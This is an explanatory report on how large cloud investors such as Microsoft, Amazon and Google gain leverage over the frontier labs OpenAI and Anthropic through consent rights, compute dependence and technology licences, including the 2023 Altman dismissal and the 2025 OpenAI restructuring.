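# How large technology investors gain power over frontier AI labs: licences, hiring offers and consent rights

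## The labs, their investors and what leverage means

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest capability available. Two of the leading labs, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, grew with money from much larger technology companies. Microsoft has financed OpenAI since 2019, and Amazon and Google have financed Anthropic since 2023. All three investors also rent out the computers on which the labs train and run their models, and they develop AI models of their own.

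An investor of this kind may have few or no votes in the lab and nobody on its board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive. It can still influence the board's decisions. The lab needs the investor's computers and hopes for its next payment. The investor may also hold a licence to the lab's technology, and it can afford to hire the lab's staff. How much power investors have matters beyond the companies because both labs have adopted a public purpose alongside profit, while their investors answer to their own shareholders.

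### Why labs take money from cloud companies

Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. This takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), running for weeks or months. Answering customers' questions with the finished model requires more chips. Cloud companies own data centres full of these chips and rent out time on them.

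OpenAI ran into the cost of computing early. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, traced the history through more than 200 documents from a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2016 OpenAI ran its research on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, which gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. It moved to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, later that year. In 2017 it wanted 10,000 servers with the newest GPUs to train a system that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives calculated the cost and declined, so OpenAI took the project to Google. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the shortage of computing affected the public too. Early in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the service had hit its limit of 6 million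 daily users and had turned away 50 million people.

Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on capital projects, including data centres, in 2026, according to Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026). Anthropic had $895.4 billion of computing commitments by the autumn of 2026, against third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, according to the company's amended filing for its stock market listing, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The commitments stretch over many years, but a lab on that scale still needs the few suppliers that can build capacity before the lab earns the money to pay for it.

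In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law in the United States, published findings on what labs and cloud companies gain from their partnerships. They had used a legal power to demand non-public documents from the companies. One respondent believed that only a small number of developers could surpass the best models of the day, and that partnering with a cloud company was an important way to stay ahead. The labs received capital and large amounts of discounted computing. The cloud companies received equity, a share of revenue in some cases, and an early view of what AI developers would need, which one of them described as a "multi-year crystal ball".

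Some of the money also returns to the investor as sales, because each lab promised to spend billions of dollars on its investor's cloud. GeekWire quotes a 2019 email in which Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from its investment.

### The three pairs and the sums invested

FTC staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. At the start of 2025, they counted more than $20 billion of investment across the three. The total has since grown considerably, with nearly all of the growth in the two Anthropic partnerships.

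Microsoft committed $1 billion to OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz's May 2026 report on the Musk trial. The 2019 investment made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and gave it a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. The companies kept the 2021 investment private until January 2023. Microsoft paid the money out over time. By September 2025 it had paid $11.6 billion of the $13 billion total, according to its accounts, as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. By March 2026 it had paid $11.8 billion, according to a post on bubbles.town about its later accounts.

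Microsoft's stake in OpenAI shrank from about 27% in October 2025 to 24% in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Its sales to OpenAI and its share of OpenAI's revenue have grown. Together they brought Microsoft $24.1 billion in the financial year to June 2026, well above the total it had promised to invest. They brought in another $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) points out that this was more than the company made from Xbox.

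Amazon put $4 billion into Anthropic in 2023, $4 billion in 2024 and $5 billion in 2026, and may add up to $20 billion more, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Those investments total $13 billion, but Amazon's own quarterly report lists $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), so the total depends on whose filing one uses. Much of the money went in as convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Anthropic's last filing before it listed its shares in November 2026 put Amazon's stake after the sale at 14.7%. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* adds that Amazon would own 23.8% if it converted every note, but that it chose to stay within a contractual cap on its ownership.

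Google invested $2 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and another $10 billion later. Infobae dates the second investment to 2024, but that is hard to reconcile with the FTC count, because the total for the three pairs would then have passed $30 billion by the end of that year. Google also promised up to $30 billion more, and bought $10 billion of shares under that promise when Anthropic listed. On these figures, it has invested about $22 billion, and it holds 13.7% of the company. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make the $30 billion depend on revenue targets.

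The pairs are no longer exclusive. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on an investment in Anthropic, so it now has money in both labs. Observer reports that OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to buy another $100 billion of computing from AWS over eight years. In 2023, though, Microsoft was OpenAI's only large investor and its only supplier of computing.

### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would not pay for the research they planned, so they set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge of both organizations.

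The company limited what investors could earn, so people called it a "capped-profit" company. Profits above the cap went to the nonprofit, as Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* explains. Under a hypothetical cap of ten times the investment, an investor who put in $1 billion could receive at most $10 billion. Hood wrote in 2019 that the actual cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and she doubted that it was "terribly constraining".

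The directors' duties also differed from those in an ordinary company, where directors normally owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI's charter stated, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, explained that Microsoft and the venture capital firms that had invested consequently had no seats on the board. Unlike shareholders in most companies, OpenAI's investors also could not vote out directors whose decisions they disliked. Karen Brenner of New York University's Stern School of Business told Confino that it was unusual for people who supply so much capital to have no say in how the company uses it.

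Microsoft had a contractual right to block certain changes to OpenAI's structure, although this became public later. It had no right to choose directors or to keep a chief executive in his post. This arrangement was in force in November 2023 and lasted until OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

### Ownership, formal control and leverage

In most companies, the right to a share of the profits comes with the right to a say in decisions. Someone who buys a quarter of the ordinary shares gets a quarter of the dividends and a quarter of the votes. The frontier labs have separated these rights, so the word "control" has to be used more carefully than usual.

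Here, *ownership* means a share of a company's profits and value. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is almost purely ownership in this sense. Asianet Newsable estimated that the 14.7% stake was worth between $135 billion and $150 billion at the prices Anthropic proposed before its listing. The shares belong to a non-voting class, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reserves mainly for strategic business partners. Amazon also has no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings, according to Mint's *Explained*.

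*Formal control* is the right to decide or block something. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, has the right to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its special share pays nothing. The trust therefore has extensive formal control but no ownership, the reverse of Amazon's position.

*Leverage* is the ability to change another party's decision through what one could do, or refuse to do, if the two fail to agree. It doesn't require a vote or a contractual right. In 2022, for example, the goal people cited most inside OpenAI was $100 million in revenue, according to testimony in the Musk case by Mira Murati, then one of its vice presidents. She said Altman had told employees that, according to Nadella and Microsoft's technology chief, OpenAI had to reach that figure to justify the next investment, which might be as much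 as $10 billion. OpenAI enlarged its sales operation, although the published record doesn't show that Microsoft had a right to set its targets. Murati's account of Microsoft's wishes is second-hand, and a chief executive who wants more sales may find it useful to cite an investor. Even so, the pressure worked only because people at OpenAI knew that Microsoft could decline to invest.

A party's leverage depends largely on *outside options*, meaning what each side can still obtain if negotiations fail. Suppose a year of computing from its investor is worth 100 to a lab, in any unit, and the best substitute is worth 70 after accounting for the delay and expense of moving. The lab will then accept demands that take away up to 30 of that value and refuse larger ones. If a new supplier appears whose machines are worth 95 to the lab, the most the investor can extract falls to 5, even though its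 shares and contracts have not changed.

Computing was the obvious source of leverage over OpenAI in 2023, and Confino called the power to withhold it Microsoft's "trump card". Moving to another provider would have been slow. The FTC staff found that a developer may need a long time to shift its work between clouds or types of chip, and that some of the partnerships restricted the lab's dealings with other suppliers. But Confino did not report that Microsoft had threatened to withhold computing. Doing so would also have damaged Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and the Azure sales that went with it, which would have made the threat less believable and reduced the leverage it gave Microsoft.

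Leverage can shift even when shareholdings barely change. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company had relied on a single computing supplier three years earlier and now used several. Each added supplier gives OpenAI a better alternative if it can't agree terms with another. Microsoft now depends on OpenAI for about a tenth of its revenue, which also gives OpenAI some leverage.

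Anthropic's position is more mixed. It buys from several clouds, but Mint reports from the filing that it must pay AWS at least $110 billion by April 2036 whether or not it uses the machines, so moving its work elsewhere would save little of that money. It also made 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through its relationships with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, so it risks losing customers as well as computing capacity if one of those relationships ends.

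The central case is November 2023, when OpenAI's board used its formal control to dismiss Altman but took him back within five days, even though Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no board seat and no vote in the matter. Musk's lawsuit has since made public many of the messages from those days and much of the sworn testimony about them, so it is possible to examine in unusual detail what part Microsoft's leverage played.

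## Votes, vetoes and consent rights

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI through a limited partnership. In such a partnership, the general partner makes the decisions, while limited partners supply money, risk no more than they put in and stay out of management. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the general partner, and Microsoft, as a limited partner, had no part in running the company.

A partnership agreement can require the general partner to get the limited partners' approval before it takes certain steps. Investors ask for these consent rights because the managers could otherwise change the business they invested in, for example by merging it with another company or paying its cash out to somebody else. A consent right lets the investor refuse only the decisions on an agreed list, and it does not let the investor choose what happens instead.

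### The "Major Decisions" clause

OpenAI's agreement listed "Major Decisions" that needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, with each partner's approval counted in proportion to the money it had contributed. GeekWire found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 among the exhibits in the Musk case. The memo's examples of these decisions include changes to the company's structure, distributions of money to the partners, and any merger or dissolution.

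Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, which gave it a majority by itself. The other limited partners, with 15% of the weight between them, could neither approve anything without Microsoft nor block anything it approved. Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, testified at the trial in 2026 that all the limited partners had these rights, as the reporter Elizabeth Lopatto noted. They did formally, but the weighting meant that only Microsoft's approval could decide the outcome.

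If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the money, the total was about $1.18 billion and the other partners had contributed about $176 million. To outvote Microsoft, they would have needed to contribute more than $1 billion in total, even if Microsoft added nothing more. GeekWire reported that Wetter acknowledged under cross-examination that Microsoft's share at one point reached 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit entity.

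The veto also outlasted the original partnership. In January 2023, Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI Global, LLC, a new company that replaced the partnership as the vehicle for investors, according to the January 2026 court order in *Musk v. Altman*, published by FindLaw. Wetter testified that Microsoft's approval rights still covered a change of structure in 2025.

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit kept the power to choose the chief executive because the nonprofit controlled the company in which Microsoft had invested. Fortune (2023) reported during the crisis that Microsoft held a minority of that company and a holding company owned the majority. The nonprofit controlled the holding company through another company.

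| Decision at OpenAI in November 2023 | Did it need Microsoft's approval? |
|---|---|
| Changing the company's structure | Yes |
| Distributing money to the partners | Yes |
| Merging or dissolving the company | Yes |
| Appointing or removing the nonprofit's directors | No |
| Hiring or dismissing the chief executive | No |

The first three rows are examples, and the clause may have covered other decisions. Nadella testified that Microsoft had a right to participate in "major decisions" that affected its ability to commercialise the technology, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). That description could fit many decisions, but the directors did not treat Altman's dismissal as one of them. Murati, OpenAI's technology chief and the board's choice as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

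### "Zero voting rights"

Wetter said in a deposition that Microsoft had "zero voting rights". He also testified that OpenAI could not change its structure without Microsoft's approval. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to OpenAI's board, where Microsoft had no seat and no vote. Microsoft held its veto as an investor and could use it only after OpenAI had proposed something on the list of actions that required Microsoft's approval.

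One dispute at the trial was whether this amounted to control, as Musk's lawyers argued. Lopatto thought their argument was poor, because Microsoft had supplied more than 90% of the early investment and still did not have a majority of the board. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that Musk had insisted on control and most of the economic interest when the founders discussed a for-profit company in 2017. Microsoft invested far more than Musk had and got less power than he had demanded.

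People at Microsoft worried about how the relationship with OpenAI looked. Notes from an October 2020 executives' meeting include the phrase "we are effectively owning", which the court took to refer to OpenAI. The phrase is a fragment, and it is clearer evidence of concern about appearances than of any power over OpenAI's decisions.

Wetter also testified that Microsoft had never rejected an approval request. Even an unused veto can affect which proposals OpenAI makes, because a company that needs an investor's consent has good reason to find out beforehand what the investor will accept, and to drop or change the rest. OpenAI did discuss its plans early. In February 2022, more than three years before it restructured, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted to change OpenAI's unusual structure. One stated aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control, to reduce the legal risk that a charity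 runs when it benefits private parties. It is hard to tell how often the veto had this effect, because a proposal that OpenAI abandoned after an informal conversation would not count as a rejected request.

The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026, and the court dismissed the one against Microsoft. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Microsoft welcomed the jury's decision to dismiss the claims "as untimely". Because a claim can be untimely even if the facts behind it are true, the verdict does not settle the question of control.

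### The observer seat

Microsoft had no seat of its own on OpenAI's board, but the two companies' boards once shared a member. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a Microsoft director, invested in OpenAI's for-profit company and joined the nonprofit's board. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) notes that one person served on both boards for more than three years, and cites a news report that Hoffman left OpenAI's in March 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest. A director owes duties to each company separately, so Hoffman was not Microsoft's delegate. Because he had left, none of the OpenAI directors who discussed dismissing Altman eight months later also sat on Microsoft's board.

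After Altman's return, Microsoft took a seat as a board observer, which allowed it to attend meetings but not to vote. Microsoft could not have blocked another dismissal from that seat, but it would have been more likely to hear of the plan early, with time to argue against it or prepare a response.

Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024. Press reports cited by the FTC staff linked the decision to scrutiny from competition authorities. A company spokesperson said that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI and that regular meetings with stakeholders would continue. Microsoft also had people inside OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra's reporting from the trial, its agreements allowed it to place 20 full-time employees there, and that number could later rise to one for every ten OpenAI employees. So Microsoft could no longer observe the directors' deliberations, but it kept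 much of its other knowledge of the company.

### The restructuring of October 2025

The veto had its greatest known effect when OpenAI wanted to replace the capped-profit structure. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Investors would exchange their capped claims on profit for ordinary equity. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval because the plan would change its structure.

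OpenAI also had a deadline, because a group of investors led by the Japanese company SoftBank had made its financing conditional on the conversion closing by the end of 2025. Without Microsoft's consent, OpenAI could not convert and would not receive the new money. GeekWire reports that Microsoft and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on September 11, 2025 and gave themselves 45 days to agree final terms.

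The main issue was how much of the new company Microsoft should receive for its old claims. According to the court order, those claims were capped at a total of $92 billion: $20 billion for the $1 billion Microsoft invested in 2019, $12 billion for the $2 billion of 2021 and $60 billion for the $10 billion of 2023. The $60 billion cap was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025, which would double it in about four years.

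Because Microsoft's claims were capped, the share of OpenAI it received in exchange for them depended heavily on OpenAI's valuation. If the claims were worth $50 billion, for example, they would equal a third of a company worth $150 billion but only a seventh of one worth $353 billion. The real calculation was harder, since the claims were worth more if OpenAI did well. Each bank's estimate favoured its client. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion.

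The memorandum set Microsoft's stake at 32.5%. New shares issued to SoftBank's group then reduced it to about 27% by the time the deal closed on October 28, 2025. That stake was worth about $135 billion at the implied valuation of $500 billion. The companies said in a joint announcement (OpenAI, 2025) that Microsoft "supports" the board's decision to go ahead.

The deal also removed the limit on Microsoft's returns, changed its licence and committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it take on OpenAI's new cloud work before OpenAI offered it to a competitor.

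It is hard to say how much of this Microsoft owed to its veto. Its existing claims were valuable, and any fair conversion would have given it a large stake in exchange. Refusing would also have been expensive, because Microsoft had billions of dollars in a company that needed the SoftBank money. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to convert and had only until the end of the year to do it, which put Microsoft in a stronger position than an investor without a veto.

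### Microsoft's stake and votes today

Microsoft's stake had fallen to 24% by September 2026, according to the Infobae figures given earlier. The companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, and the new terms call Microsoft a "major shareholder" without giving a percentage, according to the news site techyes. Nadella acknowledged in court in May that Microsoft held more of the for-profit company than the nonprofit did, and said this was because Microsoft had taken a risk.

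Microsoft owns more of OpenAI's public benefit corporation than OpenAI's nonprofit does, but it has no right to choose the corporation's directors. Under an agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit's board has the sole power to appoint them, even though the nonprofit is a minority shareholder, for as long as it holds a special class of shares called Class N. The board can also remove directors.

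This settles who appoints the board, but not whether Microsoft's shares carry votes on other subjects, such as a merger. The 2019 veto clause came from an agreement between partners. Microsoft now owns shares in a corporation, so the clause may no longer apply in its original form.

### What the FTC staff found

Court cases have revealed much more about Microsoft's rights than about Amazon's or Google's. The best official comparison is the FTC staff study of January 2025. A year earlier, the commission had sent all five companies compulsory orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, and they supplied information until September 2024. The staff said their findings were not a formal legal or economic analysis.

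The agreements gave the cloud companies equity and left open the possibility of an investor one day buying its lab outright. Documents from some of the companies discussed this, and others expressed less enthusiasm for it.

The staff's findings on consultation and control are more cautious. At least one partnership allowed the cloud company's executives to consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. Neither right is a veto, but notice can still be valuable, as the events of November 2023 suggest, because it gives an investor time to react before a decision takes effect. The staff added that the companies had used these rights to different degrees, and that the rights varied in how much they could affect a lab's daily operations.

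The exclusivity terms could restrict a lab more directly. In at least one partnership, the lab effectively could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its investor's cloud. It also could not keep a substantially better model on its own service to attract customers. This suggests that a delay in preparing a model for the investor's cloud could hold up the lab's own release, even though the investor had no vote on the launch. Several partnerships also limited what the lab could offer to competing cloud companies.

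The phrase "at least one" appears often because the staff anonymised confidential information and blacked out parts of the report. These terms may not all apply to the same investor. For example, the right to advance notice may belong to one company and the restriction on releases to another.

Two of the commissioners, both Republicans, supported publication but objected to Section 5, the staff's discussion of what the partnerships might lead to. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, pointed out that the study had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships. He thought this was too little to support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships themselves, and advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". But he also wrote that the commission must ensure that large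 technology companies do not control AI developers in order to weaken potential competitors.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objection. She valued the detail about the partnerships but disagreed with parts of the report, and suggested that future work might examine whether agreements between these companies lead to products that restrict free speech.

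Their criticism affects some findings more than others. The terms on equity, consultation and exclusivity come from Section 4, which describes what the staff saw in the documents. The discussion of how hard it would be for a lab to change its cloud supplier comes from Section 5, where the staff were partly predicting the effects of contracts, so those conclusions deserve more caution.

### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

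In January 2025, FTC staff cited press reports that Amazon and Google both held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Anthropic's listing documents show that Amazon's shares are still non-voting and that Amazon has neither a board seat nor a board observer. Even if the cap on its ownership did not apply, exchanging all its notes for shares would not by itself give Amazon a vote.

The direct evidence that Google has no vote is older, from press reports published before January 2025. Anthropic reserves its non-voting shares mainly for strategic business partners, which describes Google as well as Amazon, so Google probably still has no vote.

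On paper, Amazon has less power inside Anthropic than Microsoft had inside OpenAI in 2023, and the same is probably true of Google. Microsoft had no vote either, but it could stop a merger or a change of structure. No comparable right for Amazon or Google is publicly known. One could still exist, because an investor with non-voting shares can obtain a veto through a separate contract. Microsoft's veto became widely known only through a lawsuit, more than six years after it first invested.

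Investors also have less say in choosing Anthropic's board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, so an investor could not take control of the board by buying ordinary voting shares. It would have to persuade the trustees or the directors they chose.

### Why the veto could not bring Altman back

A veto lets an investor preserve an existing arrangement but not restore an earlier one. Replacing Altman as chief executive was not among the decisions that Microsoft could block, so it could not prevent his removal on November 17, 2023. Once he was out, a right to refuse changes could not bring him back. Only the directors could reinstate him, and Microsoft could not order them to do so or call a vote of the investors to replace them.

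Because of the veto, the directors would have needed Microsoft's approval to merge OpenAI with another lab or close it down. They could also have foreseen that OpenAI would later want Microsoft's consent for something else. But a threat to refuse future requests is strongest when the other side needs an answer soon, as OpenAI did in 2025, when it wanted to convert by a fixed date and had investors waiting. The directors faced no such deadline in November 2023, since they could leave Altman dismissed indefinitely without asking Microsoft for anything.

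Microsoft influenced who joined OpenAI's next board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had rejected some proposed directors and approved others, according to California Insider. Bret Taylor, who became chairman, said that the outgoing board technically made the appointments. Nadella's objections were not binding under the partnership agreement, so any influence they had must have come from elsewhere.

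## What a licence to the lab's technology gives the investor

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology was one likely source of its power over the lab. An intellectual property (IP) licence is permission to use something that another company owns, such as software, a trained model or a confidential method. A company that only buys a supplier's service loses it when the supplier fails, but a licensee that already holds a copy of the technology may be able to carry on alone. The licensee therefore has less to fear if a dispute escalates.

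How much protection this offers depends on what the licence covers, and on whether the investor employs people who can use the material.

### What an investor could still do if the lab collapsed

The narrowest kind of access is through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its answers. The customer does not get a copy of the model, so if the lab runs the servers and shuts down, the service stops regardless of the contract's terms.

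A copy of the model weights is much more useful. If the licence survives the lab's insolvency, the investor can load the weights onto its own machines and go on serving customers with the lab's last model indefinitely. But it can't learn from the weights how to make a better one.

The investor also needs some of the lab's source code. Inference code is the software that runs a trained model, and weights are of little use without it. Finetuning code lets the investor train the model a little further on new data, for example to adapt it to legal documents. The code for training a model from scratch matters most in the long run, because the investor could use it to try to build a successor. The investor would still need training data, thousands of chips and engineers who could diagnose failing training runs.

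Unpublished research includes the methods and results a lab keeps secret from competitors. This might be a technique not yet used in any product, or the results of failed experiments, which would save another team from repeating them. If the lab collapsed, the investor could use this research to plan a better model than the last one the lab released.

Microsoft's contract divides the technology along similar lines. In their joint announcement of October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". They excluded model architecture, weights, inference code and finetuning code from that category, and said that Microsoft "retains" its rights to them, which suggests it already had those rights. They did not mention the code for training from scratch. It may count as a confidential method, in which case Microsoft's right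 to it ends sooner than its right to the weights.

The definition of research IP also includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. If OpenAI kept its strongest model for its own researchers, Microsoft could use that model only while its research rights lasted.

### Why the licence is worth more with the staff

A model loses commercial value as competitors release better ones, so an investor holding only the weights and code would have a current product at first, but it would fall behind. The files record what the engineers did, but much less about why they did it or which alternatives they had tried. New problems also appear when a team trains a larger model, and people who have worked on earlier training runs are more likely to recognise the cause.

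If the lab's researchers moved to an investor that had no licence, they would know how to build the next model but would not normally be allowed to bring the lab's code and secrets with them. They would have to rebuild the software first, and the investor would have nothing to sell in the meantime.

A licence and the lab's staff can be worth more together than separately, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a licensed model earns the investor 100 in its first year, in any unit, and two thirds less each year after that. It earns 100, then 33, then 11, or 144 over three years. Suppose the staff, without a licence, need two years to rebuild the technology and then earn 100 in the third. An investor with both could sell the old model at once while the staff used its code to keep replacing it. It would earn 100 every year, or 300 in total. That is 56 more than the 244 from adding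 the two separate sums, because the staff would not have to spend two years rebuilding. The figures leave out salaries and computing.

In 2023, Microsoft's licence partly protected it against OpenAI's collapse, a possibility that Nadella discussed publicly that November. The licence could have kept existing products running, but Microsoft would have needed OpenAI's people, or others as good, to stay at the frontier.

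Microsoft's contract with OpenAI may also have been an obstacle. Under changes the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do most work as well as people can. The word "now" implies that the earlier contract had restricted Microsoft's pursuit of AGI, so any researchers it hired in 2023 might not have been free to use OpenAI's technology for everything they had been doing before. It is less clear how such a restriction would have applied if OpenAI had collapsed.

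On its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft described using its licence to OpenAI's IP to test its products and reduce the cost of running them. One example was a change to Researcher, a tool in its Copilot assistant, that matched the amount of reasoning to what the user wanted and shortened the wait for an answer. These improvements to products built on an existing model don't show that Microsoft could build the next model from OpenAI's code.

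Microsoft is trying to build that ability separately. On the same call, it presented its own MAI models, including one for transcribing speech and one for making images. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, observed that the revised partnership left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. A stronger team of its own would make the licence more useful to Microsoft, because more of its staff could work with the code. It would also make Microsoft less dependent on having the licence renewed.

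### How Microsoft's terms changed

The licence has had three main versions since 2023. The table gives the terms known from the companies' announcements and from published accounts of the older contracts.

| Subject | In force in 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licensed until AGI | Licensed through 2032, including models after AGI | Licensed through 2032 |
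| Exclusive to Microsoft | Yes | Yes, until AGI | No |
| Confidential research | Apparently licensed | Licensed through 2030 or until verified AGI, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Decision that AGI exists | OpenAI | OpenAI, with verification by an expert panel | Not mentioned |
| Clouds on which OpenAI may sell | Azure | Azure for API products, any cloud for others | Any cloud |

The limit at AGI dates from the start of the partnership. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the companies' statements about it. In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. The contract became public as an exhibit in the Musk case. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it is 36 pages long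 and defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

This definition leaves much open, including how many kinds of work count as "most" and how to measure performance. The 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. Willison quotes a summary of reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave to investors. Microsoft's capped claims came to $92 billion, so it would have received most of that money.

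The October 2025 agreement made Microsoft's position more secure. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products now had a fixed end date and would continue after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the companies did not define. An independent expert panel would check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft could also use OpenAI's IP to develop AGI itself, subject to computing limits well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time. The licence excluded OpenAI's planned consumer devices.

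In February 2026, on the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that Microsoft's licence remained exclusive and that the October terms had not changed. On April 27, the companies announced the current agreement in matching statements (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can now license the same models to Microsoft's competitors.

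The two companies said nothing in April about confidential research. They described the new agreement as an amendment, so the October terms may continue, which would give Microsoft research rights through 2030. They may instead have ended those rights or agreed to phase out transfers of research. The difference matters because Microsoft would need the research more than anything else to build a successor to OpenAI's models.

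Microsoft and OpenAI have not announced what happens after the licence expires in 2032. When a licence expires, the licensee normally loses the right to use the material, even if it still has the files. Microsoft would then need a new agreement to keep using OpenAI's weights, unless an unpublished term in the contract covers this.

The partnership revision that Malik (2026) reported on July 28, 2026, in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, was almost certainly the one announced in April. Malik wrote that the companies had revised their partnership "again", but he cited no document newer than the April announcement, which already contained all the changes he listed: a non-exclusive licence through 2032, freedom for OpenAI to use any cloud, and capped payments from OpenAI through 2030. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to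 June 2026, also mentions no July revision where it describes the partnership. This is weak evidence, because the same passage mentions the October 2025 agreement but leaves out April's.

### The AGI clause as a safeguard

OpenAI's mission, according to its charter, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. An investor with exclusive rights to AGI could have used AGI mainly to benefit its own shareholders. Under the AGI clause, OpenAI could have taken Microsoft's money and sold Microsoft ordinary products for years, then kept the most powerful technology under the nonprofit's control.

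The cap on profits served a similar purpose. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, imagined OpenAI's board paying off investors at their capped return and going back to running the company for humanity. The investors would have had no legal complaint, because they had agreed to these terms.

It's less certain how well the clause would have worked. Willison describes it as cancelling all of Microsoft's commercial rights, while OpenAI's phrase "pre-AGI technologies" could mean that Microsoft would have kept its rights to the older models. The reported profit test was a poor measure of the risk to the public, since a system could be dangerous long before it could earn $100 billion. OpenAI's directors would also have had to end Microsoft's rights while relying on Microsoft's computers to run the system they wanted to protect.

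The clause was of little use to the board in November 2023. The reported test was how much profit OpenAI's systems could generate, rather than how much they had already earned, which left the board some room for argument. But OpenAI had set itself a goal of only $100 million in revenue the year before, and a claim that its systems could generate $100 billion in profit would have been hard to defend.

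OpenAI could still use the clause in negotiations. Fortune (2025) reported that, before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried it would declare this too early. This is compatible with the profit test, because a contract can leave a decision to one party and still define what that party has to decide. A declaration that ignored the definition would probably have led to a lawsuit.

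Removing a threat of this kind is worth money to Microsoft even if OpenAI would never carry it out. Suppose the licence was worth $5 billion a year to Microsoft from 2026 through 2032, or $35 billion altogether, and Microsoft feared that OpenAI would declare AGI at the end of 2027. Microsoft would then lose the last five years of the licence, worth $25 billion. It would be worth giving up as much as $25 billion to have the clause removed if Microsoft were sure of the declaration, or $5 billion if it thought the chance was one in five.

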